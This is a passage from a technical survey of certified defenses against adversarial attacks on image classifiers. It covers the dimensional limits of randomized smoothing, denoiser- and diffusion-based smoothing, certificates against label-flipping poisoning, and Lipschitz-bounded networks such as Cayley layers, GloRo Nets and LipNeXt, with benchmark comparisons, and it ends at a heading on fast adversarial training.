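Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) proved the broadest of the three results in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*. They objected that Blum's theorem is only indirect evidence, because it shows that the noise must be large but not that classification fails. Their own theorem shows that, for p above 2 and large d, a method that uses only the probabilities of the labels on randomly altered inputs cannot certify nontrivial accuracy at an ℓp radius beyond the order of d^(1/p − 1/2). The theorem comes from the theory of cotype, which classifies norms by how long sums of vectors with random signs tend to be.

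Yang's theorem covers all noise distributions, even when a scheme chooses a different one for each image. Kumar and colleagues had ended their paper by calling for noise that depends on the input, but the theorem implies that such noise alone cannot remove the limit.

The same paper has better results for ℓ1. Yang and colleagues showed that, in a certain sense, the best noise for a norm has contours shaped like the norm's Wulff crystal, a concept from the physics of how crystals form. For ℓ1 this shape is a cube, so uniform noise works well, though it does poorly against ℓ∞ attacks. On ImageNet, uniform noise raised certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 1 from 40% with Laplace noise to 49%, and at a radius of 4 from 14% to 25%. Training the network to give stable outputs under noise raised accuracy at radius 4 further, to 39%.

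### Whether higher resolution makes up for it

Cohen and colleagues anticipated the objection that a fixed ℓ2 radius means less on a larger image, and answered that larger images tolerate more noise. With noise of σ = 0.5, a hummingbird is easy to recognize in a 224 × 224 photograph but not in a 56 × 56 version. Averaging blocks of pixels, as described in the previous section, lets σ and the ℓ2 radius grow in proportion to √d, which leaves the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

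This is compatible with the theorems of Kumar and Blum, which bound either the radius for a given amount of noise or the noise required for a given radius. Neither theorem determines how much noise can be added to a photograph before a classifier stops recognizing it.

Experiments on resized images support Cohen's argument. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels per side and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes. Kumar and colleagues instead shrank the images to 16 and 8 pixels per side and kept σ at 0.12. The median image's ℓ∞ radius was largest at the highest resolution, because the network recognized noisy images much better at that size.

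But resizing leaves the task the same, and people usually collect high-resolution images for tasks that can't be done with low-resolution ones. Kumar and colleagues therefore compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, using Cohen's published results at σ = 0.25. The median ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the ℓ∞ radius was smaller by nearly the full factor of seven.

Cohen's accuracy tables show the same pattern, even with a free choice of σ. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 61% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, which corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of about 1.15 levels. On ImageNet, the same ℓ∞ radius requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, where the best certified accuracy is between 19% and 29%. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes, so not all of the difference is due to dimension, but the additional pixels clearly did not offset the drop in accuracy.

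By the same averaging argument, larger noise obscures more of the image's detail. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of an ImageNet image reduces noise with σ = 3.2, the least that could certify 8/255, to σ = 0.46. The classifier then has to sort a noisy 32 × 32 thumbnail into one of 1,000 classes, because the original noise hides any finer detail.

### Discarding dimensions

Blum and colleagues suggested combining smoothing with dimension reduction, such as principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which images vary most. Earlier defenses had used dimension reduction without any guarantee. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) makes the idea rigorous by removing features that carry little information but that an attacker could exploit, then adding the noise in the low-dimensional space that remains. Changes of any size along the removed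 directions then have no effect, so the certified region can be much bigger.

But a bigger region does not necessarily contain a bigger ℓ∞ ball. The attack in Kumar's proof brightens every pixel by the same amount, and overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs differ. A projection that keeps brightness does not shorten this attack, which has length ε√d, so the ℓ∞ radius certified from the class probabilities alone is still at most R/√d.

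Some later papers describe the curse of dimensionality as a problem for ℓ2 certificates too. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites a bound by Wu and colleagues from 2021 for symmetric noise:

ℓ2 radius < (5/√d) × r

Here r is the distance from the center within which the noise falls with a probability about equal to that of the top class. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, the ℓ2 radius doesn't shrink as d grows, although the 2024 paper concludes from the bound that it does. The typical length of the noise is about σ√d, so r grows in proportion to √d and the bound stays near 5σ. That is above the 3.81σ that CERTIFY can reach with 100,000 noisy copies.

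### Using more than the vote

The impossibility results of Kumar and Yang apply to certificates based only on class probabilities. Kumar and colleagues noted that using more information could in theory give larger certificates.

The slope of the vote, meaning how fast a class's share changes as the image moves, is one such piece of information. In Cohen's one-dimensional example, no attack can succeed, but the certified radius at x = 0 is only 0.12. Class A's share is lowest at x = 0, so its slope there is zero. The worst-case classifier in Cohen's proof has a single boundary and a steep slope, so a certificate that uses the slope can rule it out. The worst remaining classifier answers A in a band around zero and B on both sides. With that classifier, the image has to move about 0.47 before A loses its majority, so the certified radius for Cohen's example becomes almost four times as large.

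*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites several certificates that use more information than the vote, including a second-order certificate that Levine, Kumar and co-authors published the year after their impossibility result. The gain from such a certificate depends on how far a network's slopes are below the worst case. There is no gain for a linear base classifier, because Cohen's radius is already exact.

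### Choosing the noise for each image

With a fixed σ, a designer has to choose between small radii and large ones. Choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate the certificate, even though it seems to avoid this tradeoff. The proof compares two noise clouds of the same width, one around the original image and one around the altered one. If the attacker's change makes the system pick a different σ, the two clouds have different widths and the formula no longer applies.

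*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), an unrelated method despite the similar name, proves that the certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified region. One way to guarantee this is to smooth the choice of σ as well, which gives that choice its own certified radius. The system can then use whichever of several existing smoothed classifiers suits each image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports strong results at both small and large radii, which no single σ achieves, with a modest increase in computation, and higher certified accuracy than earlier input-dependent methods at most radii.

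These gains do not make smoothing much more useful against ℓ∞ attacks on large images. Each image still gets a Gaussian certificate in the ℓ2 norm, whose radius must be divided by √d to give an ℓ∞ guarantee, and Yang's theorem already covers noise that varies with the input. *Projected Randomized Smoothing* also cites a 2021 result by Súkeník and colleagues that input-dependent smoothing suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

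## Smoothing for pretrained models and corrupted training labels

In the theorem of Cohen and colleagues, the base classifier can be any procedure that turns an input into a label. In 2020 Kolter's group used this generality to develop two methods. Denoised smoothing certifies a classifier that someone else has already trained. The other method, for label-flipping attacks, adds the randomness to the training labels instead of the pixels and certifies a prediction against an attacker who changes some of those labels.

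### A denoiser in front of an existing classifier

Cohen and colleagues had to train their base classifiers on noisy images. A company that already runs a good classifier may not want to train and maintain a second one, and its customers can't retrain it. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. Each noisy copy of a photograph goes through the denoiser D and then the existing classifier f, and the vote over the resulting predictions gives the radius as before.

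The theorem applies because D and f together form a base classifier, f(D(x + η)). The certificate covers only this combined system, and f alone remains as vulnerable as before. A poor denoiser shrinks the certified radii but doesn't invalidate them. Some of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues broke also cleaned the image first, but they relied on the cleaning to remove the attacker's changes. Here the denoiser only has to remove Gaussian noise that the system itself added.

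Salman and his co-authors trained a separate denoiser for each noise level, using two losses. The first is the usual one for denoising, the mean squared difference between the cleaned image and the original:

average of ‖D(x + η) − x‖²

The second, the stability loss, is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output on the cleaned image and its label for the original:

average of CE( F(D(x + η)), f(x) )

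F gives the classifier's probabilities for each class. Neither loss needs the true label. The stability loss trains the denoiser to preserve the classifier's answer, not the image's appearance. Denoisers trained with it left strange artifacts in images but gave higher certified accuracy. For ImageNet, the researchers trained a denoiser on the squared error for about nine hours on four graphics cards, then fine-tuned it on the stability loss for another 36 to 42 hours.

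Computing the stability loss requires gradients from the classifier, which customers of a commercial service can't obtain. For that case, the researchers computed the loss on publicly available classifiers instead. The resulting denoisers worked almost as well in front of a classifier they had not been trained with. The table gives the certified accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| ℓ2 radius | No denoiser | Denoiser, no access to the classifier's gradients | Denoiser, full access | Classifier trained on noise |
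|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 48% | 50% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 31% | 33% | 52% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 12% | 14% | 39% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 4% | 6% | 29% |

The last column uses the method of Cohen and colleagues, who themselves reported 49% at radius 0.5. Retraining the classifier was still 19 points better at that radius.

Salman and colleagues also put their denoisers in front of four commercial image services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, and took the label with the highest confidence as the prediction. On 100 ImageNet photographs, adding a denoiser raised certified accuracy for all four services. The stability loss generally gave the best results. The researchers plotted these results but gave no exact figures.

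To save money, they sent each service only 100 noisy copies of each photograph. With 100 copies and a noise level of σ = 0.25, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of at most 0.37. Their ImageNet experiments used 10,000 copies, which would mean 10,000 paid queries to certify one photograph. The certificate also applies only to the model that answered those queries, so it no longer holds once the provider updates the service.

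### A diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, overtook the specially trained classifiers without training anything. Their co-authors included Kolter and two others from Carnegie Mellon. As the denoiser they used a publicly available diffusion model, a kind of image generator. During its training, a diffusion model receives images mixed with noise,

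x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

and learns to recover the original. The timestep t sets the mixture: as t grows, α_t falls and the image gets noisier.

Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image, giving x + σ · noise. Multiplying this by √α_t gives the diffusion model's mixture, provided that

σ² = (1 − α_t) / α_t

The program finds the timestep at which this equation holds, scales the noisy image by √α_t, and runs the model at that timestep. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.5 becomes σ = 1. The equation then gives α_t = ½, which means the image and the noise have equal weight at that timestep.

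A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, usually adding a little fresh noise after each one. Carlini and his co-authors ran it only once per copy and used its first estimate of the clean image, which is blurry but mostly faithful. The full process gives sharper pictures with invented details that can turn the subject into something else, and classifiers recognized these pictures less well. A single pass is also hundreds of times faster.

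They paired the diffusion model with BEiT, a classifier that labels 88.6% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues in 2019 and 57% for the best method published in between. Accuracy on unaltered images was 83% at the same noise level, compared with 67% in 2019.

The theorem is the same as in 2019, so the whole gain comes from better networks, and BEiT was also trained on additional data. A CIFAR-10 experiment gives some idea of how much the extra data matters. At radius 0.5, a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 had a certified accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 63.0% for one pretrained on a larger collection and 43% for Cohen's network. Fine-tuning the first classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so the method does not depend on extra data.

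Training on many noise levels also seems to make diffusion models better denoisers. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier was 60% accurate when the denoiser was trained only at that noise level and 72% accurate when it was trained on the full range.

With heavier noise, the advantage disappeared. At radius 3, Carlini and colleagues reached 13% certified accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20% for the adversarially trained networks from 2019. They suspected that the diffusion model generates features of the wrong class when an image is very noisy.

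Later work has mostly adapted the classifier to such errors. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) used the classifier's confidence to identify images that the denoiser had altered too much, and fine-tuned about 1% of the classifier's parameters on the rest. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) instead used the gradient to find, for each training image, noise that the diffusion model would misestimate in the most misleading way, then fine-tuned the classifier on the result.

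| Method on ImageNet | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noise, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Adversarial training, 2019 | 56% | 45% | 28% | 20% |
| Denoised smoothing, 2020 | 33% | 14% | not reported | not reported |
| Diffusion model, 2022 | 71% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion model and adversarial fine-tuning, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

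Hedayatnia and colleagues claim state-of-the-art results, but on ImageNet they compared their method only with Carlini's and tested it on 100 images. Their 74% has a sampling error of about nine points either way, so the true figure may be no higher than Carlini's 71%, which comes from 1,000 images. Their improvement at radius 3 is too large to be due to chance.

### The cost of a certificate

Cohen and colleagues computed an ImageNet certificate in 110 seconds, using 100,000 noisy copies of the image. Carlini and colleagues used only 10,000 copies, but ran each through a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 305 million. They reported a latency of 1.5 seconds per image with batches of 32. If that is the time for a whole batch, one certificate takes about eight minutes. This is more plausible than 1.5 seconds per copy, which would mean over four hours per certificate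 and about 12,500 hours on one graphics card for their ImageNet experiments.

Smoothing still takes thousands to tens of thousands of passes per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), a paper on a rival method. *LipNeXt* also calls even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate unacceptable for security-critical uses and says that lowering this chance requires many more copies. The claim about copies is overstated, because after a unanimous vote, lowering the chance from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same radius takes only twice as many.

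One way to save computation is to stop sampling early. Suppose a user only needs to know whether the radius is at least 0.5 at σ = 0.5, which requires the top class to have 84% of the vote. Forty unanimous votes establish that with 99.9% confidence, so the remaining thousands are unnecessary. However, a program can't check the ordinary confidence limit after every vote, because each check adds another chance of error. Confidence sequences are limits that remain valid however often the program checks them, though they require somewhat more votes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) credits Voráček with applying them to smoothing in 2024.

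The same paper proposes a substitute for the certificate that takes less computation, and calibrates it against real certificates. The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits how often the substitute is wrong across many inputs but does not cover any particular input. This may be enough for a user who wants an estimate for a whole dataset, but an attacker can look for inputs on which the substitute fails.

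Other methods avoid most of the sampling. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces the repeated passes with a small analytical approximation and reports 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with more than 120 seconds for standard sampling. An approximation gives a certificate only if its error is bounded, as the confidence limit bounds the error from sampling. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) uses the internal features of pretrained networks. On ImageNet, its method outperformed all the others in the comparison except those that use diffusion models, and it was 9 to 12 times faster than those.

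### Certifying a prediction against flipped labels

In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts a model's training data. For example, someone who wants a spam filter to let a particular email through can mark spam as harmless and harmless messages as spam. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) considered an attacker who can change only the labels of the training examples. Their certificate guarantees that the prediction for a given input would have been the same if any r of the training labels had been different. Earlier guarantees against poisoning covered average performance, so they did not rule out an attack on a single input.

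To apply smoothing, they treated training and prediction together as the base classifier. Its input is the list of training labels, and the noise flips each label independently with probability q. The smoothed prediction is the majority vote of classifiers trained on all these randomly altered lists. With two classes and a share p of the vote for the winner, the prediction is safe against r flips if

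r ≤ −log(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · log((1 − q)/q) )

With q = 0.4 and 99% of the vote, this certifies robustness to 19 label flips. A tighter formula certifies about twice as many but takes more computation.

Running this vote literally would mean training thousands of classifiers for each prediction. Sampling would also be too imprecise for small q. At q = 0.0001, the value that worked best on one dataset, certifying 50 flips requires the losing class's share to be below about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. Even a unanimous vote among 100,000 classifiers shows only that the share is below about 0.00007.

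Rosenfeld and his co-authors avoided both problems by using a linear classifier fitted by least squares to fixed features, which are numbers that describe each input. Its output for a new input is a weighted sum of the training labels, each 0 or 1:

w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

The classifier predicts class 1 if a weighted sum of the training labels is at least ½. The weights depend on the features but not on the labels, so random label flips leave them unchanged. The Chernoff bound, a standard inequality for sums of independent random variables, then limits the probability that the sum falls on the wrong side of ½. Minimizing a function of one variable gives this limit without random sampling, so the certificate holds with certainty.

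The method needs one matrix calculation for the whole training set, and then the work for each prediction grows in proportion to the number of training examples. On most of the datasets, certifying an input took about as long as classifying it with a neural network. The restriction to linear classifiers is a bigger limitation than the computation. The features can come from a deep network, but that network must not have learned from labels the attacker could have changed, because the proof treats the network's weights as fixed.

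The table gives results for one value of q per dataset. Dogfish contains ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish, and IMDB contains film reviews labeled as positive or negative. A classifier that always gave the same answer would be right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% with ten, no matter how many labels the attacker flipped.

| Dataset | Classes | Training examples | q | Certified accuracy, 1 flip | Certified accuracy, 100 flips |
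|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish | 2 | 1,800 | 0.0001 | 89.5% | 51.7% |
| MNIST, digits 1 and 7 | 2 | 13,007 | 0.3 | 94.0% | 89.2% |
| IMDB | 2 | 25,000 | 0.01 | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 0.012 | 71.8% | 62.3% |
| MNIST, all digits | 10 | 60,000 | 0.0125 | 56.9% | 52.1% |

The features explain much of the variation. For the digits 1 and 7, the researchers took features from a network trained on the other eight digits. For all ten digits, they used 30 simple components computed without labels.

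The benefit of smoothing is clearest on Dogfish. An attacker could change an undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of test images by flipping at most 23 training labels, chosen separately for each image. Against the same number of flips, the smoothed classifier had a certified accuracy of 81.3%. On the digits 1 and 7, smoothing helped only against larger attacks. After 100 flips, the undefended network was still 91.6% accurate, above the smoothed classifier's certified 89.2%, but after 500 flips it fell to 46.7%, compared with a certified 74.7%. The researchers described their attacks as crude, so a better attacker would probably do more damage to the undefended networks.

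Rosenfeld and colleagues suggested that their certificate also covers attacks that alter the training images instead of the labels, reasoning that a mismatched image is equivalent to a mismatched label. This doesn't follow from their proof, which assumes the attacker can't change the weights. Altering an image changes its features and therefore the weights.

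## Networks whose sensitivity is bounded by design

Randomized smoothing needs thousands of passes through a network to certify one image because it treats the network as a black box. A network built so that its scores can change only slowly as the input changes needs a single pass to give both the prediction and the certificate. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces ten years of work on such networks. Two groups at Carnegie Mellon released influential versions in early 2021. Kolter's group built layers that cannot amplify a change, while Fredrikson's group left the layers unconstrained and trained the network to keep its sensitivity low.

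### From a margin to a radius

Suppose that the predicted class leads its closest rival by a margin m, and that this margin has a Lipschitz constant of K, so it can fall by at most K for each unit of ℓ2 distance that the image moves. The prediction then stays the same within a radius of

R = m / K

If the top class leads by 3 and K is 10, the certified radius is 0.3. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the radius, because the lead and K scale by the same factor.

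Researchers often know a constant L for the whole list of scores instead of one for each margin. One score can fall while another rises, so a margin can change up to √2 times as fast as the list. The prediction is therefore safe at radius ε if

m > √2 · L · ε

Most of this work uses a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, as in the 2018 convex-bound experiments. With L = 1, the margin must then exceed 0.2.

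### Why the layers should be orthogonal

Finding a K that is valid but not far too large is difficult. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted in 2013 that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector.

This product can be a very loose bound on the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles the horizontal part of its input and halves the vertical part, and the next layer does the opposite. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs stacked, the product is about a million while the true constant is still 1, which makes the certified radius about a million times too small.

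Dividing each layer by its own Lipschitz constant reduces the product of the constants to 1, but the product is still a loose bound on the network's sensitivity. Each pair of layers now shrinks its input to a quarter of its size, so after ten pairs only about a millionth remains and the scores hardly respond to the image.

An orthogonal layer, such as a rotation, avoids both problems because it preserves the length of every vector. Its constant is exactly 1, as is that of any chain of orthogonal layers. The ReLU also has a constant of 1, but it discards negative values and so shortens many vectors. Most networks of this kind replace it with MinMax, which outputs both the larger and the smaller of each pair of values.

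### The Cayley layer

Researchers already had many ways to make an ordinary fully connected layer orthogonal, but image classifiers rely on convolutions, layers that slide small filters across the image. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, found a direct way to make convolutions orthogonal. They used the formula

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and A is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns reverses the sign of every entry. Q is orthogonal for every such A. In two dimensions, A contains a single free number a, and Q is a rotation by twice the arctangent of a. For a = 0.5, the rows of Q are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and for a = 1 it is a quarter turn. Training can change a freely by ordinary gradient steps, and the layer remains a rotation.

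Applying this to a convolution directly would take too much computation. Written as one matrix, a convolution with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 65,536 rows and columns, and the formula requires an inverse. The Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, splits the large matrix into 1,024 separate 64 × 64 matrices, one for each frequency. The layer then works in four steps:

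1. It applies the Fourier transform to the input and to the filter weights.
2. At each frequency, it subtracts from the weight matrix its own conjugate transpose, which gives the complex-number equivalent of a skew-symmetric matrix.
3. It applies the Cayley formula to each of these small matrices and multiplies the input by the result.
4. It transforms the output back.

The Fourier transform preserves length, so the whole convolution is orthogonal if every small matrix also preserves length. In tests with 32-bit numbers, the output's length was between 0.99999 and 1.00001 times the input's.

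The layer's filters must wrap around the edges of the image. The layer also can't skip pixels to shrink the image, so the network shrinks it by rearranging blocks of pixels into extra channels. The computation needed for the inverses grows with the cube of the number of channels.

Trockman and Kolter trained their networks with a hinge loss, which is positive until the correct class leads every other class by a set margin. They set the margin to √2 · L · 0.5, which certifies a radius of 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a Cayley network with an architecture from Wong and Kolter's earlier work classified 75.3% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 59.2% at a radius of 36/255. BCOP, the best earlier orthogonal convolution, reached 75.1% and 58.3%. AutoAttack, a strong set of attacks, reduced the Cayley network's accuracy to 65.1%, so its true robust accuracy was between 59.2% and 65.1%.

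Some cruder methods, which keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without making the layer orthogonal, did almost as well, coming within a percentage point or two. Trockman and Kolter suspected that controlling the constant mattered more than orthogonality, and that orthogonal layers might show their advantage only in deeper networks. But in their experiments, deeper residual networks did not improve certified accuracy.

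### An extra class for images that cannot be certified

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, put the certificate into the network's output. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one extra class, ⊥, which means "cannot certify." If the network's top class is j, the score of ⊥ is

the largest value of ( score of class i + ε · Kᵢ ) over all other classes i

where Kᵢ limits how fast class i can gain on class j. This is the highest score that any rival could reach, relative to j, under an attack of length ε. If j still has the highest score, the prediction is certified. Otherwise the network answers ⊥.

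Suppose the scores are 4.0 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", and ε is 36/255. If K is 8, ⊥ gets a score of 3.63 and the network predicts "cat". If K is 12, ⊥ gets 4.19 and the network abstains.

As with smoothing, an attacker can still cause abstentions. But an attack of length ε can lower the margin by at most ε · K, so an image whose margin is large enough for a radius of 2ε keeps its certificate after the attack.

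Training uses a standard classification loss in which ⊥ is never the correct answer. The loss penalizes the network whenever it can't certify the right class, which pushes it to widen the margins or reduce K. To find each layer's constant, the program repeatedly multiplies a vector by the layer's weights and their transpose, which turns the vector toward the direction the layer stretches most. A few repetitions per step are enough during training. When training ends, the program repeats the multiplication until it converges. After that, K is fixed and applies to every image.

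Leino and colleagues proved that using a single K for all possible inputs need not reduce certified accuracy, even though a network may be much less sensitive near real images than elsewhere. If a classifier can certify a finite set of images with a separate local constant for each, some other classifier gives the same answers and can certify them all with one global constant. Their proof constructs this classifier by making the score grow steadily with distance from the boundary between classes. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a network.

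On CIFAR-10, training reduced the computed bound on the network's Lipschitz constant to 15.8, several orders of magnitude lower than for a normally trained network. A search for steep places showed that the true global constant was at least 11.0, while the average steepness found near test images was 3.7. Using 11.0 instead of 15.8 would have raised certified accuracy from 58% to about 64%, so multiplying the layers' constants to get the bound lowered certified accuracy by at most about six points.

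The certified accuracy was 58.4% and the accuracy on unaltered images was 77.0%, about the same as for the Cayley network. The greatest advantage was speed. Certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 0.4 seconds, compared with 42 minutes for the convex bound and more than ten hours for smoothing. Smoothing reached a higher certified accuracy of 64.2%.

### Deeper networks and ImageNet

Until 2023 the best Lipschitz-bounded networks were shallow and worked only on small images. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, traced part of the problem to skip connections, which add the input x of a few layers to their output g(x). If g has Lipschitz constant K_g, the usual bound for the sum is 1 + K_g. That bound is exact only if x and g(x) point in the same direction for the worst input, which is unlikely in high dimensions. If they have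 the same length and are at right angles, their sum is √2 times as long as x instead of twice as long. Over twelve blocks, the factor of √2 compounds to 64 and the factor of 2 to 4,096.

Their solution was to put only one convolution inside each skip connection:

x + Conv(x)

Each LiResNet block adds its input to the output of a convolution. This sum is itself a convolution, so the program can compute its Lipschitz constant directly. MinMax units between the blocks make the network nonlinear. On CIFAR-10, a plain convolutional network's certified accuracy fell from 64.0% at 6 blocks to 59.2% at 12, and the network failed to train at 18. LiResNet's certified accuracy rose from 65.5% to 66.3% and then 66.6% at the same depths.

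They also replaced the GloRo loss, which penalizes only the closest rival class. When there are many classes, the closest rival keeps changing. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, it changed for more than 30% of the images in each of the first 100 passes through the data. The new loss, EMMA, adds to every wrong class's score the amount by which an attack could raise it. For each wrong class, it uses the attack radius that the network can already certify against that class, up to a maximum of ε. Training therefore concentrates on correct answers first and on robustness later.

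The resulting ImageNet network classified 45.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.0% at a radius of 36/255. No deterministic method had produced a certified accuracy on ImageNet before. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took less than a minute.

Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, argued that small errors in the layers' bounds multiply with depth, so stacking more blocks eventually restricts the network too much. They added eight wide orthogonal layers at the end of the network and trained it on additional images from a diffusion model, after discarding the 20% on which an ordinary classifier was least confident. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 rose to 78.1%. Much of this came from the additional images, since *LipNeXt* lists the same design at 69.8% without them.

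### Billions of parameters

Lipschitz-bounded networks remained small by modern standards because keeping the layers close to orthogonal takes so much computation. In *LipNeXt*, from January 2026, Kai Hu, Haoqi Hu and Fredrikson removed much of that work. A Cayley layer stores an unconstrained matrix and converts it to an orthogonal one whenever the network runs. LipNeXt stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it by multiplying it by a small rotation:

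X ← X · exp(Δ), where exp(Δ) ≈ I + Δ + Δ²/2

Here Δ is a skew-symmetric matrix that the optimizer computes from the gradient. The approximation works because large networks train with small steps. It needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update, and the program corrects the accumulated errors once per pass through the data.

LipNeXt also eliminates convolutions. Many modern networks apply a separate small filter to each channel. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that such a filter, if it wraps around the edges, preserves all distances only if it has a single nonzero value of 1 or −1. That filter can only shift the channel by a fixed number of pixels and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 85.0% with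 this design, 62.2% without the shifts, and 79.0% when all the channels were shifted. LipNeXt doesn't use attention, the main component of transformers, because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The table gives ImageNet results. The researchers trained a separate network for each radius, so no single network achieves all the figures in a row.

| Network | Parameters | Unaltered images (network for 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Unaltered images (network for 1.0) | Certified at 1.0 |
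|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, 2023 | 86 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet with wide orthogonal layers, 2023, generated images | 83 million | 49.0% | 38.3% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet, 2025 | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| BRONet, 2025, generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
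| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's gain over earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks is large at radius 1.0. At 36/255, it is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has less than a twentieth as many parameters, although BRONet's best result used generated images and LipNeXt's did not.

In experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, widening the network improved certified accuracy at radius 1.0 more than deepening it did. At a depth of 32 blocks, doubling the width, which quadruples the number of parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again raised it to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 blocks to 64 raised certified accuracy only from 26.2% to 26.9%, and at 128 blocks it was 26.8%. The paper's claim of favorable scaling in both dimensions therefore holds much better for width.

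On small datasets, larger networks can even perform worse. On CIFAR-10, a larger LipNeXt had a certified accuracy of 43.3% at a radius of 108/255, compared with 45.9% for a smaller one. The researchers attributed the drop to the overfitting that Kolter's group had earlier found in adversarial training. When trained with generated images, a network with 512 million parameters reached 81.7% at 36/255.

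### Speed against accuracy

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the two leading approaches against ℓ2 attacks. On ImageNet, smoothing has much higher certified accuracy. At radius 1.0, LipNeXt reaches 22.4%, compared with 37% for the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 and 54% for the diffusion-based method from 2022. Even at radius 36/255, LipNeXt certifies fewer images than Cohen's networks did at 0.5, a radius more than three times as large. Cohen's networks were trained on ImageNet alone, so additional data can't explain the difference.

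A system with Lipschitz certificates, however, could certify every image as it arrives. Its certificates also don't have a 0.1% chance of being false, although they assume that the layers' constants are correct to within rounding error. An accuracy of 41% may be the best available to a user who can't accept that chance or wait for thousands of passes through the network, but it is low for a classifier in real use.

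## Fast adversarial training, which gives no certificate

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a classifier is robust. Practitioners still seemed to prefer it to certified methods, according to *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020). Adversarial training keeps more accuracy under attack, works for different threat models and, unlike smoothing, doesn't slow down prediction. Its main drawback was training time, which Kolter's group cut from days to minutes on CIFAR-10 in 2020. The group also described two ways adversarial training can fail.

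### Why PGD training takes so long

Ordinary training processes images in small groups called minibatches. For each minibatch, it runs the network forward to compute the loss and backward to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, then updates the weights. An attack needs the same two passes to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and PGD repeats them at every step because the gradient changes as the image changes. Training against a K-step PGD attack therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

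Mądry and colleagues trained against a seven-step attack on CIFAR-10, which took about four days on one graphics card for their large network. On ImageNet, one group used 53 graphics cards to train against a ten-step attack, and another used 128 for a 30-step attack.

### Reusing the gradient

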